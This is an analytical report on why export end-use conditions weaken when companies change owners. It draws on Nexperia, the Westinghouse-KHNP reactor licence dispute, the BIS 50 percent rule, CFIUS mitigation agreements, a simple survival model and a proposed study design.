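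Nexperia's Dutch managers make a similar claim in a lawsuit. In November 2026 they sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). The defendants include Wingtech's founder and two of Nexperia's own Chinese units, and Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times (2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). An executive launching products and a plaintiff seeking damages both have reasons to exaggerate, but they agree that a separate Chinese operation now exists.

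On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber placed further limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). It ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The Dutch court can control shares in a Dutch company, but it cannot itself enforce its orders in Dongguan. Ownership may change again, since the court's appointees plan to ask investors about buying a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

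### The 50 percent rule

Before September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new company and buy through it until BIS found and listed that one too. BIS intended the Affiliates Rule to remove the need to find and list each new company.

The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. In an example in the Federal Register, one listed firm owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of Company D, they apply to D as well. The two listed firms' combined share of D is only a quarter, but the rule calculates ownership separately at each level. This method can also exclude companies in which listed firms have a larger share. If listed firms owned 49 percent of C, and C owned all of D, neither company would be covered.

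Exporters have to work out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them even for an innocent mistake. If an exporter knows that a listed firm holds a stake in a customer but doesn't know how large the stake is, the exporter must establish its size, find an exemption or apply for a licence.

The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, a legally separate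 subsidiary is once more outside its parent's listing, unless it acts as a front for the parent.

A percentage threshold is attractive mainly because it applies without anyone having to act. If a listed firm bought half of Cedar, Alder would need a licence for its next shipment, even if Cedar had told nobody. The arms rules, by contrast, depend on DDTC hearing about the sale. A percentage is also easier to check than influence, and many exporters already apply the same threshold under Treasury sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) calls the old position a "significant loophole".

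The objection to the rule is that people can control a company while owning far less than half of it. BIS acknowledges in its guidance that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control", according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Wu ran Arm China against the wishes of its main shareholders. After June 2023 Mars owned no shares in Alpi, but Alpi's next sale still needed Mars's consent. If Mars had been on the Entity List, the rule would have applied to Alpi while Mars held 75 percent of it and stopped applying once Mars held a pledge instead. A listed owner with exactly half of a company could take it outside the rule by selling one percent to a friendly buyer.

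BIS has partly addressed this by treating a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for more checks, and it can still list a company by name. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the hidden control, a problem the percentage threshold was supposed to solve. BIS also invited comments on a lower threshold, which would catch more hidden control but also more companies whose listed shareholder has no say in how they are run. A test based on control would be more accurate, but exporters seldom see their customers' shareholder agreements.

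A broader rule may also make officials more cautious and lead them to list fewer companies. Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, told the ownership-data vendor Kharon that listing one unit could now affect a whole group, including parts that the Pentagon relies on.

The rule could also lead to the opposite error, restricting a company after its owner has lost control of it. A Dutch court has taken away Wingtech's votes in Nexperia, but Wingtech still owns the company economically, so the rule would probably restrict Nexperia if it came back into force. Nexperia could ask BIS for an exclusion.

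### The five cases compared

| Case | Condition | Who changed | When the authorities knew | What they did | Where the capability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpi Aviation | Report the sale to the government | Shareholders, 2018 | About two years later | Ordered the buyer to sell | Italy; copying alleged but unproven |
| Magnequench | Keep production in the US for five or ten years | Shareholders, 1995 | Before the sale | Approved it; no known enforcement | Mostly China |
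| Amesys | None known | Owner of the product, 2012 | After press reports in 2011 | Opened a criminal investigation | With the successor firms, then Egypt |
| Arm China | Arm's licence, plus export law on new designs | Majority owner, 2018; practical control, 2020 | Publicly known in 2020 | Registered a new legal representative in 2022 | Delivered designs remain in China |
| Nexperia | None known at purchase | Shareholders, 2017–19 | From the start | Emergency order and court measures, 2025 | Split between Europe and China |

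Alpi is the only case in which a condition was reasonably clearly breached, and that condition concerned reporting the sale rather than using the drones. In the Magnequench case, the condition had probably expired. Amesys and Nexperia had no enforceable end-use condition for a new owner to break. Arm China's licence stayed in force, and no public evidence establishes that it was breached, but Arm had no quick way to enforce its rights over who ran the company.

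These five disputes are among the best known of their kind because something went wrong. Purchases after which the new owner kept every promise would not have made the news, so the five cannot show how often conditions fail. They do suggest that governments can lose control even when they know who the buyer is. The buyer went unnoticed at Alpi, but at Magnequench and Nexperia the authorities knew who the owner was and had either set a condition that ran out or never set one.

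## When have conditions survived a change of ownership?

In 1987 the American company Combustion Engineering licensed its reactor technology to South Korea, on condition that the Koreans get US approval before re-exporting it. The company's business has since had Swiss-Swedish, British, Japanese and Canadian owners. The Koreans still needed American cooperation to sell reactors to the Czech Republic in 2025, and they paid heavily for it.

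This is the strongest known case of a condition outlasting changes of ownership, but only the supplier changed owners. The recipients, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), stayed under state control.

### Korea's reactor licence

The Swiss-Swedish group ABB bought Combustion Engineering around 1990. In 2000 ABB's nuclear business became part of Westinghouse, an American reactor maker then owned by BNFL, a British state company. Toshiba bought Westinghouse in 2006 for about $5.4 billion, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield bought it out of bankruptcy in 2018. *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package* (Ko, 2026) reports that Brookfield now owns 51 percent and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns the rest.

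The Koreans took a second licence in 1997, for the System 80+ design, and later developed their own reactor, the APR1400. They say it is independent Korean technology, but Westinghouse says it derives from the licensed designs. No court or arbitrator is known to have decided who is right.

The answer matters because of 10 CFR Part 810, the US Department of Energy's rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes. Part 810 covers American companies and also some transfers by their foreign licensees. If it covers the APR1400, what KHNP must do depends on the customer's country. The department has approved transfers in advance to a list of countries that includes the Czech Republic, and for these it mainly requires a report. A transfer to a country not on the list, such as Saudi Arabia, needs specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy.

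KHNP could not complete either procedure alone. *웨스팅하우스 v. 한전·한수원 분쟁의 비판적 분석* (Shin, 2026), a Korean law journal article, recounts that the department took the view that only an American company, or one under American control, could report a transfer, and sent back KHNP's own filing. KHNP therefore needed help from Westinghouse, its competitor for the same contracts. Selling Westinghouse's shares did not change this, because the company was still in Pennsylvania and subject to American law.

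### The lawsuit and the settlement

Westinghouse had profited from this position before. After KEPCO won a contract to build four APR1400s in the United Arab Emirates, it signed a cooperation agreement with Westinghouse in 2010. Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years* reports that Westinghouse supplied about $2 billion of equipment, including all the reactor coolant pumps. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent at the time, supplied the turbine generators.

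By 2022 KHNP was pursuing sales in Poland, Saudi Arabia and the Czech Republic. That October, Westinghouse sued KHNP and KEPCO in a federal court in Washington. It asked the court to declare that Part 810 covered the APR1400 and the planned transfers, and to forbid the two companies from sending the designs abroad. Westinghouse argued that the Department of Energy might hold it liable for unapproved transfers. It also said that KHNP had conceded the need for its support during the Emirati sale (S&P Global, 2022).

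The Korean companies replied that only the US Attorney General could sue to enforce the rules, and that any dispute over the licence belonged before arbitrators in Korea. The judge, Amit Mehta, dismissed the case in September 2023 because a private company had no right to enforce Part 810. As Cooley and Andersen (2026) point out in *When Export Controls Meet IP*, Westinghouse had told the court that its request was separate from the 1997 licence, so Mehta did not consider whether the Koreans had broken it. He also did not decide whether the APR1400 contained licensed technology.

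Westinghouse appealed, but the parties settled on January 16, 2025, eight days after the American and Korean governments signed a memorandum on nuclear exports. The appeals court dismissed the appeal the following month.

The settlement is confidential. Korean newspapers published its main terms that August, and Shin pieced them together from press reports and parliamentary records:

- For each reactor they export, the Koreans pay Westinghouse a $175 million fee and buy $650 million of its goods and services.
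- Westinghouse keeps North America, Japan, Britain, Ukraine and the European Union as its own markets. Blue Roof Politics' *Secret Deal Takes the Shine Off South Korea's Nuclear Export* notes an exception for the Czech Republic.
- Before the Koreans export a new design of their own, such as a small modular reactor, Westinghouse checks whether it is technologically independent.
- The agreement lasts 50 years, then renews every five years unless both sides agree to end it.

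KHNP signed the Czech contract in June 2025.

### Why did the Koreans pay after winning in court?

Westinghouse followed KHNP's bids closely because it stood to lose work whenever KHNP won a contract. But this commercial interest gave it no power to enforce Part 810, as the court confirmed. Sixteen months after winning in court, the Koreans accepted terms that, in Shin's view, largely gave Westinghouse what the court had refused.

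After the ruling, KHNP still needed a filing that the Department of Energy would accept only from an American company. This need was probably the main reason the conditions survived. Public law created it, and Westinghouse could charge for making the filing.

KHNP may have settled for other reasons. The arbitration was still open, and Asia Business Daily reports that even people in Korea's nuclear industry disagreed about whether the country owned the underlying technology. KHNP was also in a hurry. Shortly after the settlement, KED Global's *KHNP, Westinghouse end legal dispute; Korea nears Czech nuclear deal* (2025) reported that the company expected to sign the Czech contract by the end of March. Korean companies also wanted to help build reactors in the United States.

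The requirement to get American permission therefore survived, but it had become partly a source of income. Part 810 exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the reported settlement terms deal with fees, purchases and markets, and none restricts what a customer may do with a reactor.

The companies may also be able to set the commercial terms aside when it suits them. In October 2026 the US Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion plan to build eight large reactors in the United States, and World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that two would be Korean designs. If the reports of the settlement are right, it had left the US market to Westinghouse.

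The same talks could make the licensee a part-owner of the licensor. *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Korean consortium has an option to buy 5 to 10 percent of Westinghouse at a discount if the company goes public. Owning shares might not bring access to the technology, though. Lee Jeong-yoon, who heads a Korean nuclear-safety group, told Ko that Toshiba could not access American reactor designs even when it owned all of Westinghouse.

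### Owning a company without seeing its secrets

The United States has standard arrangements for keeping a foreign owner away from a company's technology. Suppose Elm, a British group, wants to buy Alder, which does classified work for the Pentagon. Alder would lose its security clearance, and with it the classified work, unless it limited Elm's influence.

Under a *special security agreement*, Elm can take part in running Alder but has no access to classified information. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, has long owned its American subsidiary on these terms. Under a *proxy agreement*, Elm hands its votes to American citizens who run Alder independently. Elm collects the profits and keeps a say in only a few major decisions, such as a merger or a sale of the business.

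CFIUS, the committee that approved the Magnequench sale, can impose conditions even if the company does no classified work. It negotiates a *mitigation agreement* for each purchase that worries it, so the terms vary. The CFIUS column below is based on the measures listed in the committee's annual report for 2025.

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement | CFIUS mitigation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
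| Who sits on Alder's board? | Elm's directors and a larger number of independent Americans, whom the Pentagon approves | American proxy holders, whom the Pentagon approves, and nobody from Elm | Sometimes a director or observer approved by the government |
| Who may see what? | Elm's staff see nothing classified, and Alder controls their visits and messages | The same, with less contact between the companies | Often only authorised people may see certain technology or data, sometimes on separate networks |
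| Who checks? | A security committee of cleared directors, and the Pentagon every year | The proxy holders, and the Pentagon every year | Security officers, outside auditors or monitors, and usually at least two government agencies |
| What happens on resale? | Alder must report the talks, and a new foreign owner needs a new agreement | The same | CFIUS can review a new foreign buyer, and Elm may need approval to increase its own stake |

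Cedar signed one certificate and might never hear from an American official again. These agreements, by contrast, put people inside Alder whose job is to notice problems, and they require the owner to deal with the government regularly. They also give Alder a strong reason to report a resale, because the new owner could not keep the classified work without the Pentagon's consent.

One weakness of these arrangements is that the independent directors still depend on ordinary company law. In a case that CFIUS resolved in 2024, a company's majority shareholders arranged for all its independent directors to be removed. This left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million, according to CFIUS's enforcement page, which does not name it.

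### How well does CFIUS monitor its agreements?

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, after ending 23 and substantially changing four during the year. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the total was down from 242 a year earlier, and officials made 40 site visits, compared with 79 in 2024. Even if every visit was to a different company, the visits covered about one agreement in six.

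The enforcement page lists nine penalties since 2018, totaling about $91 million. Eight were for breaking agreements or orders, and one was for submitting false information, including forged documents. The most recent ones are from 2024. The annual report mentions no fines for 2025, though Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove there were none.

CFIUS does not publish a count of all violations and says that many lead to no fine, so we cannot tell from the penalties how often companies keep their promises. One company breached an order by transferring assets to a foreign-controlled business, and officials sent it a letter instead of fining it. CFIUS says it has generally reserved such letters for limited, unintentional first offences that did no harm.

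Some breaches happen during the sale itself. In another 2024 case, a foreign buyer had agreed that certain sensitive assets would go to a protected subsidiary when the purchase closed, but the companies failed to ensure this. CFIUS, which had the power to undo the sale, found out and concluded that the buyer could have gained access to the assets. The companies agreed to an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

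### T-Mobile: a breach during a merger

T-Mobile US, whose largest shareholder is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, signed an agreement with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its planned merger with Sprint, a rival mobile phone company. The companies completed the merger in April 2020.

CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021. It also found that T-Mobile was slow to report some incidents, which delayed the committee's investigation, and that the violations harmed national security. T-Mobile paid $60 million. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), CFIUS announced the penalty in August 2024 and called it the largest in its history. The article adds that naming the company broke with the committee's usual secrecy.

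T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) reports the company's statement that the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. T-Mobile said the data never left the law enforcement community and that it reported the matter in a timely manner, though CFIUS evidently disagreed about the timing.

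This is some of the most direct evidence that a change of ownership can cause a violation. The breaches began four months after the merger, and the company blamed the integration work. A company has reasons to prefer that explanation to carelessness, but it is plausible, because merging two phone networks means moving a lot of data between systems with different access rules.

The merger brought Sprint, previously under the Japanese group SoftBank, into T-Mobile. T-Mobile's foreign parent did not change, because Deutsche Telekom already controlled it. CFIUS did not publicly accuse Deutsche Telekom of trying to get the data. The agreement was in force, T-Mobile knew about it, and government agencies were monitoring it, but T-Mobile still broke it, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the new owners' intentions.

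The $60 million fine was small for T-Mobile, equal to about six and a half hours of its 2024 revenue of roughly $81 billion. Being named in public and the prospect of needing CFIUS's approval again may each have mattered more.

### What the successes have in common

KHNP needs clearance from the American government for its next export, and a foreign-owned defence contractor needs to keep its American security clearance to win its next classified contract. Because these needs recur, breaking a condition puts future business at risk, whoever owns the company.

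Requiring repeated approval has not always kept conditions in force. Arm could not direct its Chinese venture even though the venture wanted each year's new designs, and the UAE avoided the approval requirement by changing contractors.

The successful arrangements also bind a company within the supplying government's jurisdiction. Westinghouse remained an American company under every owner, and so would Alder under Elm. But CyberPoint was also an American company, and its promises did not bind the staff who left. Jurisdiction over T-Mobile made the penalty possible but did not prevent the breach.

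In both kinds of cases where conditions survived, somebody had a reason to notice violations. Westinghouse had an interest in KHNP's sales because the two companies were competitors, and independent directors have a legal duty to watch for violations. CyberPoint also noticed the problem, but it could not stop the UAE from moving the contract.

Finally, the American government knew about the foreign buyer and could set terms before the sale. That was also true of Magnequench, but the main condition there had an end date. Part 810 has no end date, and a special security agreement normally lasts as long as the foreign ownership does.

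This does not show that such agreements usually work, because the public record includes neither the leaks that special security agreements prevented nor the leaks that nobody noticed.

### What the conditions cost

Blue Roof Politics reports that Democratic Party lawmakers in Korea called the Westinghouse settlement a "slave contract". Shin objects that Westinghouse's basic patents on the technology had already expired. The company could still charge for the technology by treating its computer codes, test data and safety-analysis methods as trade secrets, which have no fixed term. KHNP said in its defence that the terms were not fair but left room for a profit, according to a press report that Shin cites.

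Asia Business Daily puts the price of each Czech reactor at about 13 trillion won. The licence fee would be a little under 2 percent of that, and the required purchases about another 7 percent. KHNP gets equipment and services for those purchases, so the loss from them falls mainly on Korean suppliers. The newspaper estimates that Korean firms will be left with about 4 trillion won per reactor after Czech companies receive their promised 60 percent of the work and Westinghouse receives its share.

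Terms like these give a partner a reason to stop using the supplier's technology. After the Emirati sale, Korean companies learned to make their own coolant pumps and much of the control equipment they had bought from Westinghouse. Shin wants them to develop future reactors independently of the licensed designs, so that no American company can claim them. If they succeed, the United States will lose its say over where those reactors go, at least under Part 810.

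Foreign investors object that they pay the full price for a company they cannot fully run. An owner under a proxy agreement cannot merge the company's research with its own or choose its managers, and separate networks and outside auditors add expense. Some buyers decide the purchase isn't worth it. In 2025 the parties to seven proposed purchases abandoned them after CFIUS either found no measures that would remove the risk or proposed measures the parties would not accept.

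The Trump administration's investment policy of February 2025 also called for an end to open-ended agreements with investors from countries it considers adversaries, and for measures that companies can complete by a set date. CFIUS cleared about 7 percent of the purchases notified to it in 2025 with a mitigation agreement, compared with about 15 percent in 2023, according to its own report and the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*. Dechert points out that the decline began before the policy did. A measure with a set date is cheaper for the investor and leaves officials with less to monitor. It suits a risk that a company can remove permanently, for instance by selling a sensitive unit, but is less suitable when the new owner will have access to the technology for decades, as at Magnequench.

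## Why do conditions weaken, and how much of it is due to ownership?

New owners probably account for some of the weakening, but nobody has the data to say how much. Six explanations fit the cases so far. Three depend on a change of ownership: the condition doesn't bind whoever now holds the technology, the buyer never learns of it, or the buyer has more to gain from breaking it than the seller did. The fourth and fifth are that suppliers lose bargaining power over time and governments lose interest, which would happen even without a change of ownership. The sixth is that no contract can foresee every later use, which weakens conditions under any owner but more under a new one.

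Governments should watch company sales if conditions weaken mainly because of new owners, but if the main cause is the passage of time, they would do better to review every condition every few years, whoever owns the recipient.

### Explanations that need a new owner

After some changes of ownership, the end-use conditions don't bind the company that takes over, because a contract seldom binds anyone who didn't sign it. DarkMatter is the clearest case, since it took over CyberPoint's work without signing CyberPoint's agreement. This explanation applies to asset sales, spin-offs and contracts that move to a rival, but not to an ordinary share sale.

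A buyer may also be bound by a condition without knowing about it. The closest evidence comes from conservation easements, which are restrictions on land, such as a ban on building, that bind every later owner. An organisation such as a land trust, usually a charity, holds the right to enforce the easement. In *Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements*, Kazer, Rissman and colleagues (2022) drew on interviews with experts, staff and 18 later owners. They warn that a buyer may not know the easement exists, or may know of it but not its full terms or what it will cost to comply.

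An easement is at least part of the deed, but Cedar's promise about the cameras is in Alder's files and a government's, where Dogwood's lawyers are less likely to look. Among the export cases, Sigma-Aldrich is the closest match, because its checks before the purchase missed the unlicensed shipments. The match is loose, though, because the seller hadn't known either, and both companies missed a licensing rule rather than a promise about use.

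A new owner's ignorance of the conditions is easy to correct. Kazer and colleagues recommend sending each new owner a copy of the easement with a simple summary. They also describe a government conservation office in Wisconsin that visits each property only once every five years but often searches the state's title records for sales. Alder could similarly search company registers for changes of ownership.

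Other buyers know about the promise and break it because they gain more from doing so than the old owner would have. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, developed this argument for promises that no court would enforce, such as a job for life. Workers and suppliers rely on such promises partly because shareholders appoint managers who will honor them, often people who have worked at the company for decades. A hostile buyer can replace those managers, break the promises and profit from doing so.

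They imagine a firm worth $100 that earns $10 a year and pays $70 in wages. If it overpays its workers by 5 percent, it loses $3.50 a year, which lowers its value by 35 percent. If its managers instead waste half the profits on bad investments, its value falls by only 25 percent. A buyer could therefore gain more by breaking a fairly small promise to the workers than by stopping very wasteful investment.

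The argument applies only partly to end-use conditions, because they are written down and backed by a government. But Dogwood might well have uses for the cameras that Cedar's founders never had, and might well feel less loyalty to Alder than they did. Alpi Aviation would be the best example if the Italian police were right that its buyers wanted only its know-how.

New owners can also behave better than old ones. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, compared the workplaces of listed American companies bought by private equity firms with similar workplaces that were not. Annual injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent after the buyouts. Government safety inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, which suggests that companies were not simply reporting fewer injuries. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new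 owners monitored operations more closely, which is roughly what Sigma-Aldrich did with its toxin business. Safety is a favourable case, however, because a safer factory saves its owner money, whereas Dogwood saves nothing by leaving the cameras pointed at the sea.

### A ranch with three owners

In *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (2010), Rissman and Butsic report a survey of 205 American land trusts, which had faced 43 legal challenges or violations costing more than $5,000 each. Of these, 25 involved easements, and in 16 of those 25 the dispute involved an owner who had not been a party to the original agreement.

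That is 64 percent, but it doesn't show that new owners caused more than their share of trouble, because Rissman and Butsic don't give the share of all easements that had passed to new owners. If that share was also about 64 percent, new owners were no more likely to cause trouble than the original ones.

In one of their cases, a local trust bought an easement over a 2,000-acre ranch, and the family then sold the land to a "conservation buyer" whom everyone involved had approved. A few years later, the buyer asked to build a road across the ranch to a planned housing development, a change worth millions of dollars. The trust refused. The owner lobbied its board members one by one without success, then sold the ranch.

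The owner of a nearby property had got its easement transferred to an organisation that seemed more lenient. The ranch's third owner heard about this and asked the trust for permission to greatly enlarge a house, then asked it to transfer the ranch's easement too. The trust refused both requests, and a year later the owner came back with plans for a smaller house that seemed to comply. The easement had survived two sales, at a cost to the trust of $15,000.

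### Explanations that need only time

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the *obsolescing bargain*. A multinational company considering a mine in a poor country can demand good terms, because it could invest elsewhere and has skills that the country lacks. But the company can't move the mine once it has dug it, so the government can then raise taxes or seize the business. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, add that local firms may learn enough to replace the foreign one.

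Alder has no mine in Cedar's country that could be seized, so only the point about learning applies. Alder has the most leverage before it ships the cameras, and loses it as Cedar's engineers learn to repair them. Iran's G3 rifle factory is the best example, because it needed nothing more from West Germany. The revolution changed who ran the factory, but the previous government could also have run it without West German help. A sale can speed up the loss of leverage if the buyer brings its own engineers.

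Later research found that the bargain often holds. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin 2009, first printed in 1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. According to Eden and colleagues, it suggested that manufacturers kept their bargaining power, especially in high technology. A company that keeps introducing new products gives the host government a reason to treat it well.

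On that evidence, Alder's conditions should last longer if it improves its cameras every year than if it sells one model and leaves. But Arm's trouble with its Chinese venture is a reason not to rely on this too much.

The supplying government may also stop caring about a condition, since enforcing it is a burden now and the reason for it may be decades old. The State Department's neglected files on misused American arms fit this explanation best, and they mostly concern governments that remained in place. Staff at land trusts, who face the same choice on a smaller scale, told Rissman and Butsic that they weighed the cost of enforcing an easement against what they expected to win. One said that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with". Of the 97 trusts that had faced a challenge or violation, 26 would have considered going to court at least once more if they had had the money.

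Governments' interest can grow as well as fade, as it did in the Netherlands in the eight years after Chinese investors bought Nexperia.

### What the contract leaves out

Lawyers have long known that contracts are incomplete, and economists asked who decides what a contract leaves out. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture, describes the answer he developed with Sanford Grossman and later John Moore. The owner of an asset may decide how to use it, except where a contract specifies the use. Hart calls this the *residual control right*.

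His example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two sign a long contract for coal but can't list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash becomes the problem. The contract may allow the mine to supply coal with a lot of ash, and the mine can demand a high price for anything better because the plant has no other mine nearby. The plant could have avoided this by buying the mine at the start, since the plant's owner could then have told the mine's manager which coal to dig.

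End-use conditions have the same kind of gap. Suppose Cedar promised to watch a coastline with the cameras, and new software later lets them recognise people on the beach. If the promise doesn't mention recognition, Cedar's owner decides whether to use it, both before and after a sale. Cedar's founders might ask Alder first because they know what Alder meant by the promise, while Dogwood, as the new owner, would have only the text.

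Magnequench fits the poor-wording explanation best, because its buyers' promise apparently did not cover copying the machines. Poor wording also causes trouble when no company is sold, as the Swiss found when a government gave away Swiss grenades.

The theory has an exception that matters for services. Hart points out that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager, because the manager could still demand a huge raise to change the coal. For the same reason, DarkMatter did not need to buy CyberPoint once it could hire the company's managers.

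### A simple model of survival

Even an unlikely failure becomes likely if it has enough chances to happen. Suppose that a company goes through ownership events at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that a condition survives each event with probability *p*. Events that end the condition then arrive at a rate of *r*(1 − *p*) a year. The chance that the condition still holds after *t* years is

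exp(−*r*(1 − *p*)*t*)

where exp is the exponential function.

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and found that half of a typical group had disappeared after about 10.5 years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by that half-life gives *r* ≈ 0.066, or one event every 15 years. Their other methods gave half-lives from 7 to 12 years.

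Nobody has measured *p*. If we assume that it is 0.5 for each event, a condition that depends on one company has a 72 percent chance of lasting ten years. The condition on a radar that one company holds for thirty years would have a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. A condition often depends on several companies, such as Alder, Birch, Cedar and the firm that services the cameras. If it fails as soon as any one of the four fails to keep it, the failure rate is four times as high, and the chance of lasting five years is 52 percent.

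These figures are probably too pessimistic because *r* is too high. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead in the year it stops reporting sales, but mergers and acquisitions caused only 45 percent of the deaths. The rest include bankruptcies, departures from the stock exchange, and a large group labeled "other". Counting only mergers and acquisitions lowers *r* to about 0.03, but leaves out many changes of control, such as the sale of a majority stake in a company that still reports its own sales.

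The rate is similar for factories. Lichtenberg and Siegel (1987) followed more than 18,000 fairly large American plants, and about 21 percent changed owners at least once in ten years, which gives an annual rate of *r* ≈ 0.024.

The table shows how the results change with both numbers. The first percentage in each cell is for one company over ten years, and the second is for a chain of four over five years.

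| Basis for *r* | *r* per year | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company deaths (Daepp and colleagues) | 0.066 | 94% / 88% | 72% / 52% | 55% / 30% |
| Mergers and acquisitions only (Daepp and colleagues) | 0.030 | 97% / 94% | 86% / 74% | 76% / 58% |
| American factories (Lichtenberg) | 0.024 | 98% / 95% | 89% / 79% | 81% / 65% |

If *p* is 0.9, changes of ownership are a minor problem at any of these rates. If it is 0.1, a condition that depends on four companies may well fail within a few years. *p* therefore matters more than the rate of ownership changes, but only the rate can be estimated so far, because *p* has not been measured. *p* probably also varies a lot with the kind of ownership change, since a share sale leaves the promise in force and an asset sale may not.

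The model also assumes that events arrive at a steady rate. Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age, which supports this. But Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala found in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm* that buyers sell 27 percent of the plants they acquire within three years and close another 19 percent. At Lichtenberg's rate, only about 7 percent of plants would change hands in that time. Sales therefore come in clusters, and the months after a takeover are a good time to ask whether the new owner plans to sell anything on. The chain of four is also crude, because the condition is hardly in more danger if somebody buys Birch a year after it has delivered the cameras.

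Most importantly, the formula leaves out every failure that has nothing to do with ownership. If those happen at a rate of *h* a year, the share of failures due to ownership is

*r*(1 − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *p*) + *h*)

With *r* at 0.066 and *p* at 0.5, the numerator is 0.033. If *h* is 0.01, ownership accounts for about three-quarters of all failures. If *h* is 0.05, it accounts for 40 percent. Nobody has measured *h* either, so the formula cannot yet give the actual share due to ownership.

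### Why counting the known cases doesn't help

Known failures of conditions are a poor basis for estimating the share due to ownership, because they include only the failures that somebody found, and a change of ownership may affect the chance of finding one. Many of the known failures involved no new owner: Belarus's helicopters in Libya, the Swiss grenades, and the American vehicles that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates passed to militias in Yemen.

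Reported violations can exaggerate the effect of ownership, because takeovers attract auditors, regulators and reporters. If 200 of 1,000 recipients get a new owner, and 10 percent of both groups break their conditions, there will be 20 violations after sales and 80 others. If investigators uncover half of the 20 but only a tenth of the 80, the public will hear of ten violations that followed a sale and eight that didn't. New owners would seem to be the main problem even though ownership made no difference. Reported violations could also understate the effect, since a quiet share sale gives inspectors nothing to notice.

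Companies that change hands may also differ from others before the sale. A firm that is losing money might cut its compliance staff and then look for a buyer, and an investigator who found violations after the sale could easily blame the new owner. Lichtenberg, in *Corporate Takeovers and Productivity*, found that the least productive American plants were the most likely to change owners. But *On Productivity and Plant Ownership Change*, which covers 28,294 plants in the food industry, found that plants that changed hands were generally more productive than average. Among large plants, though, owners were more likely to sell a poor performer than to close it. Whether troubled firms change hands more often may depend on the industry and the size of the plant, and nobody has checked whether they do among companies that hold controlled technology.

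Sometimes the condition may even cause the change, as it may have done when the UAE replaced CyberPoint.

### A comparison that would isolate ownership

The ideal experiment would be to sell some recipients at random and leave the others alone. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) uses a good substitute to study how takeovers affect research. It compares how much companies changed after a friendly merger with how much others changed after their mergers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so they were probably similar beforehand.

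He measured the novelty of the companies' research by how often later patents cited their patents. At the acquired companies, it fell by about 60 percent relative to the others. The decline came from takeovers by companies in unrelated lines of business. Inventors left both groups at similar rates, and the decline was mostly among those who stayed. If compliance works the same way, keeping Cedar's staff after a sale will not be enough to keep its compliance habits.

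A study of end-use conditions could copy this design. Researchers would list foreign recipients of controlled technology that had agreed to a sale, and separate the sales that went through from those that failed for reasons such as a bank withdrawing its loan. They would have to leave out sales that a government blocked on security grounds, because the risk of misuse caused those sales to fail. Inspectors would visit both groups on the same schedule and without warning, like the safety inspectors in Cohn and colleagues' study, and preferably without knowing which companies had new owners. The study would need one definition of a violation and separate records of share sales and asset sales.

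One bias would remain, because a buyer's lawyers may find and stop violations before a deal collapses, so the companies that nobody bought might have unusually few. A third group, of similar companies that had never been for sale, would help show how large this bias is.

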